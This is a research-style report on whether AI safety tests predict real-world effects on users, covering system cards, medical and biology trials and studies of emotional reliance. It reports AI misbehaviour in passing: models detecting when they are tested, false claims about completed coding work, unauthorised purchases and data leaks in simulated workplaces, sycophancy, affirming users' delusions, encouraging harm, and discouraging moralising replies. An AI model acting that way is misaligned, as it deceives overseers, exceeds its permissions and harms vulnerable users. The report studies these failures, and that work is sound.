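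The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. Across mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 percent of the time. Given that disagreement, the score of 97 percent mainly shows that the model follows OpenAI's guide, which a different panel of clinicians might have written differently.

All three measures rate the model's replies, including the one drawn from real traffic. OpenAI published one result about the users themselves, an estimate that 0.15 percent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03 percent of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. The estimate comes from passive monitoring of ordinary use, so it belongs to the human interaction layer.

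OpenAI points out that estimates of something so rare are easily distorted. Suppose that 150 in every 100,000 users are attached in this way, and that a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag about 250 people, 100 of them by mistake, and the estimate would be two-thirds too high. Real detectors also miss cases, which pushes the estimate down. Even a perfect count would not show whether attached users had withdrawn from their friends, or whether the improved replies had helped them.

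### What the newest system cards test

The test for emotional reliance has since become more elaborate. In the tests reported in OpenAI's October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card, language models graded replies by whether they contained anything the company's policies disallow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied a much more capable model in September 2026, describes long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model talks with realistic but adversarial simulated users, and the direction of each conversation depends on the model's replies. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects.

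The score in these conversations is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, which can make problems look rarer than they are. Suppose a test has 100 conversations with 20 replies each, and 20 of the 2,000 replies break the policy. The score is 99 percent. All 20 violations could come from one conversation, or they could be spread across 20 conversations, so that a fifth of the simulated users received a reply that OpenAI considers unsafe. A compositional harm, made up of acceptable replies, would not lower the score.

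Other tests in the Astra card do depend on meaning across messages. In one set, on self-harm and violence, the model typically has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it. Another set covers users under 18, with whom the model should refuse romantic roleplay and avoid presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

Anthropic's recent system cards cover similar topics. In the card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as its predecessor on user wellbeing, and introduces a multi-turn test of election integrity. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers sycophancy, which Anthropic defines elsewhere as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the previous version but slightly more likely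 to give "wet blanket" replies, which are discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

The table sorts tests from these publications by what the score describes.

| Developer and model | What the test covers | Part played by real people | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance | Clinicians rated some replies | Capability |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Signs of emotional attachment in ordinary use | OpenAI monitored users' messages | Human interaction |
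| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in long conversations | None, since the users are simulated | Capability |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Replies to under-18s, including on emotional reliance | Real conversations inspired the test cases | Capability |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Factual errors | Users had flagged errors by earlier models | Capability |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | False claims about completed coding work | The score counts misleading claims, whether or not anyone believes them | Capability |
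| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Election integrity over several turns | The score counts failed and borderline replies | Capability |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 | Sycophancy and discouraging replies | The score describes the model's behaviour | Capability |

Seven of the eight are capability tests, although most of them concern harms to people. The exception comes from OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement, not from a system card. None of the eight is at the systemic layer. The election test comes closest, but any effect on an election would also depend on how many voters asked Claude for advice, believed it and changed their vote.

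Several rows involve real people, usually as a source of material. The test of factual errors starts from conversations in which ChatGPT users had complained of a mistake, so it is closer to ordinary use than a trivia quiz. But the evaluators check only whether the new model makes the mistake again, not whether the original users had believed it or acted on it.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, made a similar complaint about the card for an earlier OpenAI model. He objected that its mental health scores show only whether the model broke a policy, not whether the reply helps or harms the user, which he considered most important. A reply that recites a crisis line's number may comply fully and still leave a desperate person feeling dismissed, while an unorthodox reply that breaks policy might help.

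### Testing a model or a product

Even as capability tests, these results may not describe what people use. OpenAI ran Astra's main safety tests without the additional safeguards in its products, to check the model's own behaviour, but ran the tests for under-18s with the protections for teenagers switched on. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore means comparing the model alone with something closer to a product.

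In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that replies to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects. It fixed most of the problem by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that its chat service gives the model. Products that other companies build on the same model would not automatically get that fix, so the weakness could show up more in them than in claude.ai.

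OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces show how much such instructions can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, at a rate of 18.8 percent. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0 percent. Astra's rate was 3.4 percent without the policy and 3.0 percent with it. The benefit of asking for approval also depends on whether busy people read a request before they click "yes", and evaluators could find that out only by watching them.

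Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. According to OpenAI figures reported by the news site Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised the company's existing tests as tests 99.72 percent of the time. With Deployment Simulation, a newer method that imitates ordinary use, the figure was 5.12 percent, close to the 5.38 percent of real requests that the model mistook for tests. Deployment Simulation has better ecological validity, but it still measures only the model.

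### What system cards leave out

Google DeepMind has also relied mainly on tests of outputs. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company tested Gemini Ultra, then its largest model. The tests focused on "early indicators of potential downstream harm", such as the model's outputs. Developers ran some tests repeatedly to improve the model. Before release, the company ran others separately from the development team, using prompts the team had not seen. Human testers took part, but their job was to provoke unsafe behaviour.

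Weidinger and colleagues also note that several leading AI companies had run experiments on how their systems affect users. A company may publish such a study separately, months after it releases the model, so system cards can understate what developers know.

Timing explains part of the gap. When a developer releases a model, hardly anyone outside the company has used it for long, so the first version of a system card can't contain evidence about months of ordinary use. But developers can revise system cards. OpenAI updated the Astra card on three days in September 2026 to correct health scores, clarify its alignment tests and add new products. It could also add findings about users, but none of the changes it listed that month did.

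## Do model tests predict what happens when people use the system?

Almost all the scores in recent system cards describe a model's replies. Researchers can test whether these scores predict results in use by giving the same task to a model alone, to people with the model's help, and to people without it. Several teams have run all or part of this comparison, mostly in medicine and biology.

### The Oxford trial of medical advice

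The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to assess a medical problem as if they had it.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. Their answer on conditions was correct if at least one condition they named was on the four doctors' list.

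The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o, which had the largest user base; Llama 3, a likely foundation for specialised medical tools; and Command R+, which searched the internet before answering. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

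When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of their responses and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing a course of action and better at naming a relevant condition, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users had named a relevant condition, for example, that ratio would mean about 47 percent of the control group did. A developer who looked only at the 94.9 percent would have wrongly expected the chatbots to help people a great deal with this task.

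The scoring rule may exaggerate the fall from 94.9 percent. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, so a longer list was more likely to succeed, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The course-of-action scores don't have this problem because everyone had to pick one of five options. Those scores fell less, and for Llama 3 the fall was not statistically significant.

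### Where the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned, which shows how much went wrong before the participant chose an answer.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right course of action when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
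| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time on average, about 26 percentage points less often than when given the whole scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers, which lowered the rate by at least another 34 points.

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7 percent were correct, so people did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

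The table also offers evidence on whether model tests can predict which model will help users most. Command R+ scored lowest of the three at naming conditions when tested without users and highest when people used it, although the differences between models with users were within the margin of error. GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the right course of action when tested without users, yet neither model's users differed detectably from the control group. Three models are too few to settle this, but a buyer who chose GPT-4o for its higher score would have seen little benefit.

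The researchers read 30 conversations closely to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's reply could be. One user seems to have held back information to test the chatbot.

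The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Two people described the same brain bleed in very similar words and got opposite advice. Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026) reports that the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

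### Whether cheaper tests would have given a warning

Bean and colleagues then checked two kinds of test that developers could run without recruiting anyone. One used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 comparisons. The model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming conditions in all 30, and at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users succeeded.

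Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so developers could not have corrected the exam's overstatement of success by subtracting a fixed amount. The lack of correlation may partly be noise, since only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about the brain bleed. Even so, developers probably could not have used the exam to tell which scenarios would go badly.

The other test replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time. This is much closer to the human result than the 94.9 percent the models scored alone, so the simulation partly predicted that people would do worse than the models. It did not predict this for the course of action, which the simulated patients got right 57.3 percent of the time, about as often as the models alone.

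The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios real people struggled with. For 26 of the 30 pairings of a model and a scenario, the simulated patients chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions had no apparent relationship to real people's success in the same scenario. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are imprecise, so a modest relationship could still exist.

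Similar gaps appear outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, into tasks that people worked through with a chatbot, producing 7,336 conversations with two models. A model's accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of people using it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

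### Novices in a biology laboratory

In the Oxford trial, model tests overstated a benefit, and they may also overstate a danger. The strongest models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised the fear that they could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with physical laboratory work.

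The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that stood in for the skills of concern. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

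Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 percent). With only nine successes in total, the main result cannot show that models make no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

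Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of them got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Access could therefore have slightly reduced people's chance of success or more than doubled it, although a very large effect is unlikely.

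The trial by Hong and colleagues is weaker evidence of a gap than the Oxford trial. Bean and colleagues could give a model and a person the same scenario, but a language model cannot do bench work, so Hong and colleagues had to compare their results with benchmarks that test something else. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it did not test experts. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. One of the funders, the Frontier Model Forum, is an association of AI developers. It was consulted on parts of the trial's design but had no authority over it.

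The two trials support different responses to a high score. A developer who treats a high medical exam score as proof of benefit may release a product that helps nobody. Treating a high biology benchmark score as a warning may lead to unnecessary precautions, but that is usually the less harmful mistake.

### Where model tests pointed the right way

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), published in the same month as Hong and colleagues' trial, found that models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, raising their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The exception was a test with long written answers, where novices with and without models scored about the same. Novices with models often scored close to the models alone, and sometimes higher.

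The contrast with the laboratory trial makes sense because a novice can complete a written question by getting the right answer from a model, but still has to carry out the instructions in a laboratory. Both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

Doctors also seem to get more from a capable system than the public does. *RareLens* (2026) tested a diagnostic system of the same name with 23 doctors from ten hospitals. By the primary diagnosis stage, the system alone was still correct in 52.3 percent of rare-disease cases, doctors using it in 32.4 percent, and unaided doctors in 7.0 percent. The test of the system alone correctly predicted that it would help doctors, but they gained 25 percentage points, when they could have gained 45 by matching the system.

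Better decisions may not improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with assistance and 2.0 percent without it, and the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Because so few treatments failed, even perfect advice could have prevented failure in only about two patients in a hundred.

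When a model is tested without users, a developer can learn more from a bad score than from a good one. Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, that used written cases and no users. In 51.6 percent of the emergencies, it recommended slower care than the patient needed. Some patients would ignore that advice and go to hospital anyway, but there is little reason to expect the product to do better when a frightened person describes the symptoms badly.

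### The reply that the models were old and the users untrained

OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial by pointing out that it had since phased out the model involved. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a spokesperson said current models are significantly better at health questions and cited internal data showing fewer errors in urgent situations. A co-author of the trial answers in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

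OpenAI's reply is partly right, since models have improved a great deal since 2024. But greater medical knowledge can't close most of this gap, because the old models already named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time when they had the full scenario. That leaves only about five points to gain. A newer model would have to do better in the conversation, by asking for missing symptoms and making its best answer hard to overlook. Medical knowledge could help more with choosing a course of action, which the old models got right only 56.3 percent of the time.

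Language models still seem to be weak at asking good questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models each interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns per case. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 29 cases on average, and the models in about 16. Because the patient was the same, poor communication by the patient cannot explain the difference. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions before it gives advice.

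A system designed to ask questions may do much better. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system interviewed real patients before urgent care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. However, the study had no control group, and unlike the Oxford participants, the patients did not have to pick out the right answer alone, because a clinician went through the possibilities with them.

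The evidence on training is mixed. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of instruction in using language models, but the novices still struggled. On the one task where the researchers checked, novices who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed. This does not show that practice is useless, since people who are stuck may also ask the models for more help.

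Knowledge of the subject may matter more than skill with chatbots. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise an implausible suggestion. But they worked on different cases from the Oxford participants, so we can't tell from the two trials how much of the difference in results is due to training.

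### How to tell the explanations apart

A better trial would randomly give people an old or a new model, with or without training, and use the same scenarios throughout. Researchers would also need to score each model alone to measure the gap between that score and the users' results. If old models cause the gap, it should shrink for untrained people who get the new one. If lack of training causes it, training should shrink it even with the old model.

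Two more groups of participants would help to locate the failure. For one group, the researchers would send the model the full scenario themselves. If those participants did much better, missing information was the main problem. For the other group, the model would give a single recommendation with its reasons instead of several possibilities, which would show whether people had trouble choosing. In studies of laboratory work, an expert in using models could write the prompts for some of the novices. If those novices still failed, the benchmarks probably overstate how much the models can help with physical work.

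A large trial in China has already made part of this comparison. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. According to Veeva's listing, the trial compared people using DeepSeek, a newer model than those in the Oxford trial, with people using a search engine, and used the model alone and doctors as benchmarks. The Oxford team plans to repeat its study in other countries and languages, and over time.

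Part of the question could be answered much sooner, because Bean and colleagues have published their data. Anyone could send their participants' opening messages to a current model and count how many replies include a question about the missing symptoms. The test would work only for opening messages, because later messages depended on the old model's replies. It also could not show whether people would take the new model's advice.

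## What have studies of chatbots in use found about emotional reliance?

Researchers in the medical and biology trials could score how people did on a task, but emotional reliance has no right answer to score and may take months to develop. To study it, researchers have to follow people over time or examine past conversations, and the companies that run the chatbots hold most of those. Companies therefore carried out several of the main studies themselves and supplied money, accounts or software for others.

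These studies start with affective use, the use of a chatbot for emotional support, companionship or personal advice. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) cites polling in which 27 percent of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice or social connection. Many of these people may be no worse off as a result.

### What ChatGPT's records show

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies. In one, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed how people were already using ChatGPT. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which the user and ChatGPT talk aloud, because they expected speech to affect people's emotions more than text.

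To protect privacy, the researchers had a language model analyze the conversations without anyone reading them. The model answered up to 25 questions about each one, such as whether the user expressed affection or whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name. The researchers ran about 36 million of these checks on more than 3 million conversations. They had validated each check on only a small set of internal examples. Because the model will sometimes misjudge a single conversation, they treat the results as a description of broad patterns.

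Phang and colleagues compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations showed more emotional signs on every check, and more than twice as many on some. Most power users, however, rarely or never showed most of the signs. Only the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide these people.

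The researchers also sent users a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their chats, which suggests that the automated checks detect something real. But people chose whether to respond, and the survey may have underrepresented voice users because the invitation appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

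Over three months, most power users of ChatGPT showed stable or declining emotional signs, but a small group showed more and more. Phang and colleagues could not tell why. OpenAI's records would look the same whether a man started confiding in ChatGPT because of the way it talked to him or because his marriage had just ended.

### A four-week trial

The companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial, which can separate some of these explanations. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a professional, distant voice, or a warmer, more engaging voice. They also assigned a type of conversation: a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal topic, or anything the person liked.

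Participants filled in questionnaires about four outcomes: loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it), and problematic use (compulsive use with bad effects on the rest of life). The table shows the main estimates in points on each scale. The first three columns adjust for the time people spent chatting.

| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with open-ended | More time per day (one standard deviation) |
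|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0 to 5) | No significant effect reported | +0.03 (not significant) | No significant effect reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

At equal amounts of use, people who talked to either voice ended up very slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. If a humanlike voice were the main danger, one would expect the opposite. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most participants had little dependence that any version could reduce.

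The last column looks the most worrying, but it is the weakest evidence of causation. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat. Those who chatted longer were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Long chats may have made them withdraw from other people, or they may have seen less of their friends during a bad month and talked to ChatGPT instead. Phang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.217 between time spent and the change in socialising, so differences in time account for only about 5 percent of the variation in that change.

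### What random assignment did and did not settle

Even the comparisons between versions are hard to interpret, because the version affected how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the engaging voice averaged 6.16. When the researchers compare people who chatted for the same amount of time, they match voice users who chatted little for their group with text users who chatted a lot for theirs, and these people may differ in other ways. Adjusting for time also removes any harm the engaging voice does by keeping people talking. A company deciding which voice to release would want to know the total effect, including any effect of the extra minutes.

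The advantages of voice also shrank as daily use rose. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less and reported more problematic use than those with text. Heavy users who discussed impersonal topics became more dependent than those who chose their own topics. Fang and colleagues suggest that this could be cognitive dependence, in which people increasingly rely on the chatbot to make decisions. If so, a test that covers only emotional conversations would not detect it.

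All nine groups in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare different kinds of use but cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. Across the groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also saw slightly less of other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study. The researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or wrote very little, which probably removed many people who found the chatbot dull. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and most had never used a companion chatbot, one sold as a friend or partner. Few of them resembled the people in the top tenth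 of the power users.

Despite these weaknesses, the trial showed that OpenAI could easily have misjudged the effect of voice from its own records. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most of the emotional checks three to ten times as often as text conversations. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, text conversations were more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional engagement choose voice, so records of ordinary use overstate its effect.

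The trial also suggests that scores for a chatbot's replies may not reflect its effects on users. Fang and colleagues had a language model label ChatGPT's messages, and it labeled 47 percent of the text version's messages as empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the engaging voice and 29 percent for the neutral one. The text version also reminded people of the value of human connection more often than either voice did, a behavior that OpenAI's later guide to emotional reliance rewards. Yet at equal use, people using the text version reported the most dependence. The analysis of messages was exploratory and the differences in dependence are small, but ranking the three versions by their replies would probably have put them in the wrong order for dependence.

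OpenAI employees wrote the first study with MIT researchers and co-wrote the second. The company supplied the accounts and removed personal details from the trial's conversations before passing them to MIT. Both organisations obtained ethical approval and registered their questions in advance, which made it harder to select only flattering outcomes afterwards, and neither study presents the product very favourably.

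### How often companies see warning signs

The March 2025 studies found a small group of people with strong signs of attachment but did not estimate how many such people there are. That October, OpenAI published the estimate of emotional attachment described earlier, along with figures for possible psychosis or mania and for possible suicidal planning. Anthropic published rates for its own chatbot in early 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and McCain, 2026) looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by distorting what they believe, value or do. The study examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

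| Company | Warning sign | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible suicidal planning | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Anthropic | Vulnerable user | 1 in 300 conversations (0.33%) |
| Anthropic | Emotional attachment to the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 conversations (0.08%) |
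| Anthropic | Reliance or dependency | 1 in 2,500 conversations (0.04%) |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.08%) |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort values | 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.05%) |
| Anthropic | Severe potential to distort actions | 1 in 6,000 conversations (0.02%) |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI's estimates correspond to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and 1.2 million with signs of attachment. None of these figures shows that the chatbot caused the condition. Any product this popular, including a search engine, would have some users with psychosis. To judge whether 0.07 percent is high, OpenAI would need to know what share of similar people show such signs when they don't use ChatGPT.

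The two companies' figures can't be compared directly, because OpenAI counts users and Anthropic counts conversations. Suppose 1,000 people have 12 conversations each in a week. At Anthropic's rate, ten of the 12,000 conversations would show attachment. Those ten could come from ten different people (1 percent of users) or all from one person (0.1 percent).

In one of Sharma and McCain's examples of disempowerment, someone in a difficult relationship asks whether their partner is manipulative, and Claude confirms it without asking anything further. In another, Claude drafts an angry message and the user sends it word for word. In other conversations, users called Claude "Master" or "Guru" and asked its permission for basic decisions. The rates in the table describe the potential for such harm, because Anthropic could see the conversations but seldom what users did next. Milder forms were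 much more common, at about one conversation in 50 to 70.

People at first rated these conversations positively. This is a problem for any developer that uses ratings to decide whether a model is good for its users, since someone may rate an answer highly because they hoped for it, then regret acting on it a month later. Moderate and severe cases became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic does not know why, but suggests that its user base may have changed or that people may have grown more comfortable raising sensitive subjects.

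OpenAI has made similar observations but did not publish them. Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026) describes an internal document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*. In about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations, users ask for advice about life, and nearly half of those conversations are about conflicts with other people. The company's staff found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions, offered an analysis before it had enough context, and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a former partner will love the user again.

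The document supports the view that relationship advice is a weak spot, because Anthropic found the same fault in a different model. According to Infobae, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" with complete confidence after hearing one side of the story. The 15 percent is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how many people ask for such advice or act on it. OpenAI says it has since built a test of difficult relationship questions with help from mental health experts, and Anthropic says it adjusted its newer models to stay neutral.

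### Nineteen people's chat logs

Company statistics cover millions of people but show little about how any one person's conversations developed. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a team led from Stanford University (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) obtained complete logs from 19 people who agreed to share them. Newsbeast's *Η σκοτεινή πλευρά της ΑΙ*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the logs hold more than 391,000 messages in nearly 5,000 conversations. That is an average of over 20,000 messages per person.

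The chatbots affirmed what the user had written in almost two-thirds of their replies. More than 15 percent of users' messages showed signs of delusional thinking, and the chatbots agreed with more than half of these. In about 38 percent of replies, the chatbots told users they were exceptional, for instance that they were geniuses. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged harm 10 percent of the time.

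OpenAI objects that the study covers a few people chosen because they had reported harm or delusions, and that it reflects neither newer models nor typical use. The first point is right. Because the participants were chosen this way, the 15 percent figure does not measure how common delusions are among ChatGPT users. The study also had no comparison group. If people who use a chatbot just as heavily and remain well are also told they are geniuses in 38 percent of replies, then flattery alone does not explain why these 19 people got into difficulty.

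The logs are better evidence of how a conversation goes wrong. They show the order of events, so a researcher can check whether the user or the chatbot first introduced a strange idea, and what happened after the chatbot agreed. They cannot show what the same person would have believed if the chatbot had disagreed. OpenAI helped fund the work, and OpenAI and Google gave the team limited access to software tools. According to Newsbeast, the companies had no further role.

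OpenAI's point about newer models has some support. Most of the conversations took place with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired and which several lawsuits blame for serious harm. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relays an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report on later models. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. In OpenAI's own long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed the company's policies in about 99 percent of responses, against 86 percent for an earlier model.

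The conversations in the Stanford logs averaged about 80 messages, or roughly 40 replies. If each reply had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the policy, about a third of conversations that long would contain at least one violation. With the earlier model, nearly all would. Both shares would be lower if violations cluster in the same conversations. The improvement is large either way, but the people most affected by GPT-4o may not respond to a model that breaks the policy less often as its developers hope.

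### What happens when a company changes the chatbot

Some of the best evidence that chatbots matter to people comes from when companies changed them. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. Its developer responded by removing erotic roleplay for all users without warning. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI had announced this change in advance, but users found the new model colder.

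Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues treated both events as natural experiments. Users did not choose the date of each update, so a sudden change in mood just afterwards is unlikely to have come from their private lives. The team used 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products. Harvard Gazette reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13 percent in the 30 days before the update to 38 percent in the 30 days after on the Replika forums, and from 20 to 33 percent on the ChatGPT forums. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts about this loss, 20 percent on the Replika forums and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

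*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier working paper on Replika alone, used two further comparisons to rule out other explanations. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023. It fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after a different Replika update in June 2023. The anger was therefore neither seasonal nor a reaction to updates in general.

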